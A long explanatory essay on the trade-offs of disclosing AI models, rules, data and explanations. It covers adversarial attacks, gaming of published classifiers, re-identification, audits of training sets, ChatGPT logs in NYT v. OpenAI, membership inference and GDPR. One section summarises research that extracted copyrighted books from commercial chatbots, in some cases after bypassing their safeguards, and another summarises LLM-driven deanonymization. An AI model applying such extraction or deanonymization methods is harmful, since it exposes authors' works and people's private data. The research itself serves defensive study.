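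Now suppose the defender has to choose one kind of model and announce it. The attacker gets 58.16% if the model is undefended and 36.41% if it is defended, so the defender will choose a defended model. The attacker then gets 0.34 percentage points more than the 36.07% they would get without the announcement.

Revealing whether a model was defended led to between three and four extra mistakes per thousand attacked images. Defended models made about four percentage points more mistakes than undefended ones on ordinary photographs, a difference roughly twelve times as large. Across all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, the announcement made no difference in seven and raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other eleven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the announcement raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and had no effect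 on CIFAR-10.

Even this small loss comes from revealing the particular choice. A defender could publish the odds, 21.53%, and then make each choice at random in private. An attacker who knew the odds would still get 36.07 with either substitute, so publishing them would not hurt the defender. As in Kerckhoffs's arrangement, the method (the odds) is public and the key (each random choice) is secret.

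The disclosure could matter more if the attacker has chosen a poor strategy. An attacker who wrongly assumes that a defended target is undefended gets 30.01, and would gain 6.4 points by learning the truth. Such attackers may be common, since Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier research had tested these attacks only with undefended substitutes. However, an attacker might simply guess that a valuable system is defended.

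Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a general trade-off between transparency and security, but their experiment tests only a small part of it. They studied image classifiers and transfer attacks, not language models or attackers who can query the target. They revealed only whether a defence existed, so they didn't test what attackers would gain from its design, the code or the weights, which let attackers calculate changes to an input directly. They also didn't measure how much outside researchers might improve a defence after studying it. The experiment does show that a defender can sometimes benefit from secrecy, which Hall and colleagues had already accepted.

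### Gaming a decision rule

Someone trying to get past a tax classifier has to change what they do or what they report. For example, a cheat might stop donating to charity because large donations are a warning sign. They can't make small changes to thousands of pixels, as someone trying to fool an image classifier can.

Gaming is possible because decision makers rely on proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they can't measure. If a proxy is only loosely connected to fraud, someone committing fraud can change the proxy and continue.

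Suppose a tax cheat faces a penalty of 10,000 if audited, and the tax office audits 30% of the returns that its classifier flags and 2% of the others. The expected penalty is then 3,000 for a flagged return and 200 for an unflagged one, so the cheat gains by avoiding the flag only if doing so costs less than 2,800.

If the tax office's classifier flags returns whose expenses are all round numbers, a cheat can easily enter less tidy figures, so the office would be foolish to publish that feature. But suppose the classifier flags shops that take an unusually large share of their payments in cash. To avoid that flag, an owner who was hiding income would have to move customers to cards, which would leave a record of it. If this added 5,000 to the tax bill, the owner would do better to stay flagged and risk the audit, so publishing the feature would do little harm.

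Secrecy reduces the value of gaming by making success uncertain. A cheat who thinks a change has a 50% chance of removing the flag will pay at most 1,400 to make it. The office can also reduce this value without hiding anything. If it audited 10% of unflagged returns instead of 2%, avoiding the flag would be worth 2,000, though the office would have to pay for the extra audits.

Cofone and Strandburg don't deny that people game systems, but they argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger and use it to justify withholding far more than they need to. Some people think secrecy is obviously necessary in law enforcement. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who called it "deeply crazy" to debate in public the tactics for catching terrorists who are listening and planning their next moves.

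Cofone and Strandburg base their argument on what a person can change. For example, a model might help a parole board estimate whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime if released. The data are a proxy for facts about the prisoner, such as past arrests and behaviour in prison. The model uses those facts to predict whether the police will arrest the prisoner again, and the board treats a new arrest as a proxy for a violent crime. A prisoner can't change the board's decision to treat arrests as a sign of violence, so the board can safely reveal it, and critics can ask whether arrests are a fair substitute. Cofone and Strandburg would usually disclose the sources of the data as well, because most people can't break into a database and rewrite their records.

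Many of the features a model uses are hard to change, even for people who know about them. If an employer tells applicants for a shelf-stacking job that its model scores tall people higher, short applicants can't make themselves taller, though they could point out that short people are better at filling the lower shelves. Other features can be changed but may be too useful to give up. If an airport flags people who buy last-minute tickets with cash, a drug smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. But the smuggler may be paying cash to avoid leaving a trail, and buying late because the drug trade works at short notice.

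Cofone and Strandburg also argue that machine learning makes gaming harder. A model may combine many features in complicated ways, so changing one may achieve nothing, and changing several together takes a lot of money or effort. This argument is less convincing if the public can download the model. A tax adviser with a copy could have a computer search for the cheapest set of changes that works, and sell it to clients who understand nothing about the model. Complexity best protects the features from gaming when people know roughly what they are but can't test combinations.

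The argument about data is also harder to apply to tax, because a taxpayer supplies much of the information on the return and can falsify it without breaking into anything. Inventing an expense is easy unless the tax office can compare it with someone else's records. The office could more safely disclose features that come from employers or banks than features that depend on the taxpayer's word.

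Cofone and Strandburg recognise that automation can make gaming more harmful. A judge who notices that every defendant has started wearing a suit can ignore suits, but a model will keep giving them the same weight until someone changes it. One model may also replace many human decision makers, so a trick that works once can work wherever the model is used.

Some responses to a published rule are harmless. If a lender announces that it values regular repayment, some borrowers will start paying on time and become safer customers. A person may also change a feature to correct a mistake the model would otherwise make about them. Cofone and Strandburg count gaming as a social problem only when it makes the proxy less informative.

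Operators have reasons to overstate the risk that people will game their systems. They can respond to gaming by building a better model or by hiding the one they have, and hiding it also protects them from criticism. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalled a feeling that people sometimes used the gaming argument "as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy, or how far anyone can explain an algorithm.

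### Designing a rule that people can see

Computer scientists have asked whether a decision maker can publish a rule and still get accurate results. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with research showing that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy large numbers of books that nobody read.

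"Strategic Classification" describes a game between Jury, who publishes a rule, and Contestant, who sees it and may pay to change some features before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features. Contestant will pay for a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. Jury can therefore predict Contestant's response and design the rule to account for it.

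Suppose the school wants children whose homes had more than 100 books before anyone knew the rule. Books cost $5 each and parents value a place at $500, so they will buy up to 99 extra books to get a place. If the school sets the threshold at 100, a family with 10 books will buy 90 more. If it sets the threshold at 200, a family with 101 books will buy 99 more, but a family with 100 or fewer won't find it worthwhile. The school can therefore publish the 200-book threshold and still accept exactly the children it wanted.

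Hardt and colleagues proved that for a broad class of costs, called separable, an efficient learning method can get as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy. They tested the method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of how much revenue spammers would lose by changing their messages. A spammer who removes a link to malicious software, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong. Because the cost of changing the reviews came from a model, the test doesn't show how spammers would have responded to a published rule.

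The theory also has more serious limits. The bookshop example, where buying books costs money and getting rid of them is free, has separable costs. *Strategic Classification* itself proves that with more general costs, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption of separable costs unrealistic, because it makes switching between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. Moving from cash sales to card sales may be expensive, for instance, but moving back isn't necessarily free.

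The school's solution is also unfair to some families. Those who started with 101 books met the original standard, but now have to spend $495 on books they don't want. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that the promise of near-perfect accuracy fails when groups face different costs and the same rule has to apply to all of them. If rich parents will buy up to 200 books, for example, no single threshold is accurate for both rich and poor children. A threshold of 200 admits rich children from homes with almost no books, while a threshold of 300 shuts out poor children who started with between 101 and 200.

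Hiding a rule may not remove rich parents' advantage, because they can pay consultants to guess it. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from results. They allow that some decisions may need secrecy to be accurate.

Hiding a rule can make decisions worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision maker who judges people one at a time and revises the rule along the way. When people can see the current rule, those with no chance of passing don't change their features. But when they can see only past rules, such as last year's university cut-off scores, some people with no chance will make changes anyway. The decision maker then sees misleading features and learns less from each mistake.

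Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the worst case has ten times as many mistakes. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. These worst-case limits don't predict what would happen at a typical university. They also assume that old rules become public, so they don't cover a tax office that never reveals any of its rules.

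Randomising a published rule may protect it better than keeping a fixed rule secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports an experiment in which simulated people pooled what they learned from a classifier's decisions. Within 100 observations, a hidden decision tree was no more accurate than if everyone had known it exactly. With a random mixture of trees, people could know every tree and its probability but not which one they would face. This resembles Swire's moving pits and the defender who publishes only the odds. Randomisation suits audits, which already involve some chance, better than parole, where two identical prisoners might get different decisions.

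A decision maker might also disclose only part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) argues that full disclosure can benefit the system but isn't always the best strategy. Its method chooses a classifier together with a deliberately ambiguous public description of it, to make decisions as accurate as possible. But disclosure has purposes other than accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit needs to know which fact counted against them, and a description designed to steer behaviour may not tell them.

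These results come from mathematics and simulations, in which researchers decide how people will respond. For a practical example, Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys, But Not the Way You'd Think* describes the early days of web search, when site owners filled their pages with popular search terms to rise in the rankings. So many did this that it stopped giving anyone an advantage, and search engines later changed their methods to counter it. This is one columnist's recollection, without measurements, so we can't tell from it how much damage the gaming did or how much of it came from disclosure. Site owners didn't need a published formula, since they could change a page and watch where it appeared in the results. Tax evaders have no such ranking to watch, so a tax office has a better chance of keeping its warning signs secret.

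## What harm can follow from publishing the data?

If a tax office published the records its classifier learned from, deleting the taxpayers' names would not make the records anonymous. The remaining facts can single out one person, and anyone who knows those facts from another source can link the record to a name. Researchers call this re-identification.

### Why deleting names fails

Suppose each record still shows the taxpayer's postal area, date of birth and sex, and 25,000 people live in the area. If their birth dates span 80 years, the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex is about

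80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400

That is more than two combinations for every resident. If birth dates fall evenly over the period, the chance that nobody else in the area shares a given resident's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^24,999 ≈ 0.65

So about 65% of residents are unique. Adding a fact with ten equally common values, such as a broad type of job, raises the share to about 96%. The office could leave out the job and publish only the year of birth, which would give 160 combinations with an average of 156 people in each. But a tax return contains dozens of other facts, and few people in one area have exactly the same income.

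To attach a name to a unique record, an attacker needs a second list that includes names. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the medical records of state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched it to the medical records by postcode, birth date and sex to find the record of the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney later estimated that these three facts single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

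Records of what people do can identify them too. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches, as OpenAI (2025) recalled in a court filing against the newspaper.

Later that year, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to pick out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of them were wrong. By comparing the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb, they found records that very probably belonged to two named reviewers.

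The Netflix attack needed structured tables of ratings and dates. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to re-identify people from ordinary text. The models extract clues about the writer, search for people who fit them, and compare the best candidates in detail. With internet access, their system identified users of the discussion site Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles, which would take a human investigator hours. It also identified participants in a set of interviews that Anthropic had published, as did *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). A publisher can't recall data once people have copies, so it has to consider future methods of re-identification as well as today's.

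### What auditors found in published training sets

Training data taken from the web often includes names because nobody removed them. In April 2023, researchers released DataComp CommonPool, which pairs 12.8 billion images with captions. They took the images and captions from snapshots of the web made between 2014 and 2022, and published a table of links and captions with a program that fetches the images. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2.2 million times.

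In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random thousandth of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to read text in the images and flag names and official numbers. Many of the flags were false alarms, so they checked the flagged samples by eye before counting them. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

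Hong and colleagues' most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search led to 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They matched 168 résumés this way. Each one stands for about a thousand in the full collection, so they estimated that the collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because the search was mainly in English and many real applicants have no public profile. Some of the résumés mentioned a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

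To protect people, CommonPool's curators ran a program to detect faces, and the download program blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimated that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images. The dataset also records where each detected face is, which helps anyone who wants to extract the faces. People can ask for their data to be removed, but only if they know it is there.

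All the material in CommonPool was already on the web, but Hong and colleagues argue that people lose the "practical obscurity" of scattered information when someone gathers it in one place. A résumé on a forgotten page may have had few readers before it joined a collection that other people download and search. This is a good reason to think the risk of harm increased, but the audit counted exposed documents and did not look for people who had suffered fraud or harassment as a result.

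An earlier collection, LAION-5B, contains links to more than 5 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He had selected entries that LAION's own filter rated as probably unsafe and compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Specialist organisations confirmed about 1,000 matches.

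LAION withdrew the collection that month. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 suspect links. Anyone who had downloaded the original still had the old links, and the withdrawal did not change models already trained on the images.

Thiel could run this check because LAION had published its data. A company that scraped the same websites privately might have collected the same images without any outsider finding out. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to publish less, for fear of legal trouble.

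### Developers who publish their training data

A few developers of language models publish nearly all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models. It used pattern-matching to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in Dolma, the 3-trillion-token collection used for the first of these models. The institute masked these details in documents that contained five or fewer of them and removed documents that contained more. It also provided a form for people who wanted their information removed.

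Apertus, which Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in 2025, uses similar masking. Its developers also excluded pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by early 2025, even when those pages appeared in older snapshots of the web. They can't easily remove one person's details from a finished model, so they offer operators a filter that blocks those details from the model's answers if the person requests deletion.

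The Common Pile, a collection of about 8 terabytes released in 2025, contains only text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. This restriction mainly addresses copyright and doesn't protect the people described in the text. Court judgments, for example, are free to copy but full of names and accusations.

Pattern-matching finds details with a regular form, such as email addresses, but not a sentence saying that the only dentist in a certain village is under investigation for fraud. Deleting every such sentence from trillions of words would require judging what each sentence reveals when combined with other sources. These projects have shown that developers can publish training data on this scale, but they have only reduced the privacy risk, not removed it.

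### Describing data without releasing them

Some rules let developers describe their data instead of publishing it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition doesn't require developers to release their training data, but it requires "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

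The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

| | Open Source AI Definition | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to follow it** | Developers who want to call a system open source | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
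| **Public datasets** | List them all and say where to get them | Name the large ones and describe the rest |
| **Scraped websites** | List all publicly available data | List the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| **Private data** | Describe its origin, scope, selection and processing | Describe it in general terms |

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model learned from a résumé on a small personal website. The site would probably fall outside the top 10%, so the EU summary might not mention it. If the summary names CommonPool, the engineer can search that dataset. The Open Source AI Definition is more useful here, because its list should lead to every public source.

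Neither rule helps much with private records. If a hospital trained a model on patients' files, an outsider would have to trust the hospital's description of them. Some open-source advocates objected to the Open Source AI Definition because it accepts such a description in place of the data. They argued that nobody can fully study or modify a system without its data. The Open Source Initiative answered that requiring release would rule out open-source AI in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data. A description is a reasonable compromise in such cases, but it can't reveal errors that the developer hasn't noticed.

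### Handing over users' conversations

Usage data raise a different problem because people supply them to use a service and often expect them not to be shared. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce or an illness, for example, has not made the question public as they would by posting it on a website.

The largest dispute over such data arose in the copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and other news outlets asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

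The two sides then disagreed about what OpenAI had offered. The outlets wanted all 20 million conversations, whereas OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only those related to the outlets' work. The outlets estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or about 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI proposed answering questions about the rest with software that sorts conversations by topic.

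In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identifying it by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI objected that the sample would still contain private facts that don't identify anyone directly, such as details of a person's finances, health or immigration status. It also complained that the court had let the Times keep its own staff's AI conversations private.

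Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but found them outweighed. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order controlling how the parties could use the material. Wang also found that conversations unrelated to news were relevant to the case, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT.

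District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. OpenAI had cited an earlier case in which an appeals court limited the disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

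OpenAI's filing compared the order to the AOL release, but anyone could download AOL's data. Here only the parties' lawyers and experts get access, and a court order restricts what they do with the data. The remaining danger is that someone leaks or misuses the conversations. De-identification might not protect users for long if that happens, because Lermen and colleagues' method works on ordinary text.

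Stronger redaction can also make the data less useful. In a motion for sanctions, which gives only one side's account, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, in the data OpenAI first delivered in December 2025. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, but the outlets complained that it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

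In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the outlets asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and concealing its ability to search the rest. OpenAI replied in August that the outlets were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

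OpenAI says it has complied with the January ruling. In late November, OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* listed the year's main filings and rulings but no decision on sanctions. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the central question, whether copyright law allows OpenAI to train on the articles, was also still open in early November.

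Users' conversations can reach outsiders without a court order. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI lets other companies' staff review conversations without users' consent.

### Copyright, and what secrecy costs the public

Publishing training data can also expose a developer to copyright claims. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of its sources. Book authors cited this when they sued Meta that July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its data only as a new mix of publicly available material. A company's lawyers would have an obvious reason to recommend such a change, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it.

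The sums at stake can be large. In the OpenAI case, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Developers may still win. In June 2025, one judge ruled for Meta, and another found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. The US government also sided with OpenAI in the Times case, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Until higher courts settle the matter, a developer that publishes its data gives potential opponents evidence they would otherwise have to obtain through a court.

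Publishing copies of protected works may also infringe copyright, whether or not training on them does. Publishing links instead reduces this risk but creates other problems. By April 2025, 21.4% of the CommonPool links that Hong and colleagues tried had failed, so later researchers can't examine exactly the same data. Someone can also take over an abandoned web address and put up different images to corrupt future models. Each download also sends requests to other people's websites, whose owners have to pay for the traffic.

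These harms affect developers and website owners. When data stay hidden, the public loses a way to find out why a model is biased. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared image models trained on two published LAION collections, one with 400 million samples and the other with 2 billion. Among the larger models, those trained on the bigger collection were 65% more likely to label a photograph of a Black man as a criminal and 69% more likely to do so for a Latino man. Among the smaller models, those trained on the bigger collection were less likely to apply these labels. An outsider could have found the labels by testing the models, but needed to know which data each model was trained on to connect the labels to the size of the collection.

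Checking for bias can conflict with privacy. To see whether past tax inspectors treated an ethnic minority unfairly, a researcher needs to know which taxpayers belonged to it, but adding ethnicity to each record makes people easier to identify. The tax office could instead publish totals, such as how many people in each group its inspectors investigated and how many they labelled as fraudulent. Totals for large groups reveal little about any one person, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, can further limit what they reveal. But totals can't show whether an inspector was wrong to call a particular return fraudulent, because checking that requires reading the individual file.

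## Can a model reveal its data, and can the data expose the model?

If a tax office published its trained classifier but sealed the taxpayers' files, the files would stay private only if training left no trace of individual files in the weights. Conversely, if a developer publishes its data but hides its weights, an attacker may be able to use the data against the model.

### How a model stores its training data

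Training a language model adjusts its weights, passage by passage, to make the actual next token more likely. A single passage usually changes the weights very little, but if the same passage comes up many times, the adjustments can add up until the model gives its exact wording a high probability. Researchers call this memorization. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out.

The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so one attempt says little. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the chance that a model would produce the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the 50 correct tokens:

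p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and someone would need about 200 attempts on average to get it word for word. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model rarely gives 50 tokens in a row such high probabilities unless it has memorized them.

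They applied this test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from the pirated Books3 collection, moving through each book about ten characters at a time. For two books, the table gives the share of the text in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
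| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

All four rows describe books that Meta used in training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues recovered the whole 304-page book by giving the model the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then repeatedly feeding its output back to it. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

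The researchers also tried books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended, to check that they weren't mistaking good guesses for memory. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and well-known quotations. In one 2025 novel, no passage had even a 10⁻¹³% chance of appearing in the output.

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, were memorized far less than *Harry Potter*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. This is fairly reassuring for someone whose résumé appears on one obscure web page, because the most heavily memorized books tend to be popular, and text repeated on many websites is easier to memorize. For example, the seven largest models had all memorized the same parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations.

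But a low average doesn't show which passages a model has memorized, and it doesn't protect a person whose medical history is among the 0.6%. The standard test can also miss much of what a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone who already has part of a document may therefore be able to recover much more of it than the standard test suggests.

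### Extraction without the weights

Cooper and colleagues had the weights, so they could calculate exact probabilities and search for the most likely continuation. Customers of a commercial chatbot can't do either, and also face refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these obstacles prevent extraction in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models, using only the ordinary query interface. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

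Ahmed and colleagues recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing safeguards, which they had to do for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, leaving them with 4.0%.

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they don't show which company protects its data best. Ahmed and colleagues also chose books they expected to work, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. But the experiments show that a developer can keep its weights secret and still leak long passages of its training data. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

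### Working out whose records a model learned from

An attacker may be able to do harm without recovering a record, just by working out that it was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a tax office trained its classifier on people it had investigated, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the office investigated the neighbour.

The simplest method works because models usually do better on records they were trained on. An attacker who knows the neighbour's details submits them and checks how confident the model is. The attack works best on a model that overfits, meaning it matches its training records so closely that it does worse on new ones. However, some records are easy for any model, so high confidence may mean only that the neighbour's record is one of them.

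A stronger attack allows for this by training a number of reference models, some with the neighbour's record and some without it. If the real model's answer looks more like the answers of the models trained with the record, the record was probably in its training data. This takes a lot of computing power for a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the attack on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*).

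The attack worked, but not very well. In practical settings, its AUC stayed below 0.7, which means that given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, it would rank the training passage higher less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That could support a suspicion that a passage was in the training data, but not prove it. An unusual record may be easier to identify than an average one, though, because fewer others resemble it.

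Membership inference can also work on published totals. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri and colleagues cite a successful 2008 attack on combined genetic data that the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations had released. A tax office that publishes totals for small groups could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### What an explanation can give away

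People who face an audit or lose a benefit have a strong claim to know why, and de Laat would give them a full explanation even where the public gets none. One common type of automatic explanation states how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. This is the gradient again. For a logistic classifier with score s, the figure for feature i is

s × (1 − s) × wᵢ

When the model's confidence s is 80%, s × (1 − s) is 0.16. At 99% confidence, the product is 0.0099, so every figure in the explanation is about sixteen times smaller. Since an overfitted model tends to be more confident about people in its training data, unusually small figures suggest that a person was one of them. An office that withheld the score but released these figures would still reveal a good deal about the model's confidence.

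Shokri and colleagues were the first to study such leaks extensively. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, identifies two other ways such leaks can happen. An explanation may reveal how close someone is to the boundary between two decisions. It may also help an attacker choose small changes to test how stable a decision is, and models often respond differently to such changes for people in the training data. Integrated Gradients and LRP, two methods that divide the score among the features, generally leaked less than raw gradients.

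The same figures can reveal the model. Copying a logistic classifier with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries if each answer contains only a probability. But a taxpayer who received the exact score, s, and the exact gradient could copy the model from a single letter. They would divide each number in the gradient by s × (1 − s) to get the 1,000 weights, and then solve for the remaining constant.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for a simple two-layer neural network. The number of gradients an attacker needs to copy the network depends on its size but not on its number of input features. In their experiments, copying models from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying them from predictions.

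Much of the danger comes from precision that most recipients don't need. Few tax offices would send anyone a thousand exact figures. An office might write that the taxpayer's expenses were high for the trade, which is enough to start an appeal but helps very little with the calculation above.

Other types of explanation can also expose the data or the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as claiming 2,000 less in expenses. This helps the recipient, but it also reveals a point near the model's decision boundary. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists studies in which attackers used counterfactuals to identify training records and copy models, and used other explanations to infer a person's race or gender or reconstruct a face. An explanation that cites similar past cases may leak data most directly, because if the cases are real, it shows one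 taxpayer another's file.

A model that people can read may reveal more about its training data than a black-box model. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Naretto and colleagues in which membership inference succeeded more often on decision trees and surrogates than on black-box models. Surrogates are simple models trained to imitate complicated ones so that people can understand how the complicated ones work. A likely reason for the result is that a detailed tree can have a branch that only one training record followed. De Laat wanted designers to build interpretable models so that more people could inspect them, but these results suggest that a tax office should merge any branches that describe only a few taxpayers before opening such a model to inspection.

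### When does a model count as personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. If a model's weights contain such information, publishing the weights means publishing personal data, and the developer needs a legal basis for doing so.

Ireland's data regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a trained model can be personal data. The board replied in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them, so regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

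- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain the data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident

When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, they should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, so the answer depends on who has access to the model. The EDPB notes that a regulator might reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that unknown people can attack in unknown ways. A fraud classifier could therefore be anonymous inside the tax office but stop being anonymous once the office publishes it.

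The two conditions also call for different protections. A filter that removes names from a chatbot's answers may satisfy the second condition but does not help with the first, because someone with the weights can run the model without the filter. Tests help, but the EDPB warns that passing them proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. It expects developers to record their tests and report how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights.

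A company that uses someone else's model should also make a suitable check that the developer didn't obtain any personal data in it unlawfully. If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the original training broke the law.

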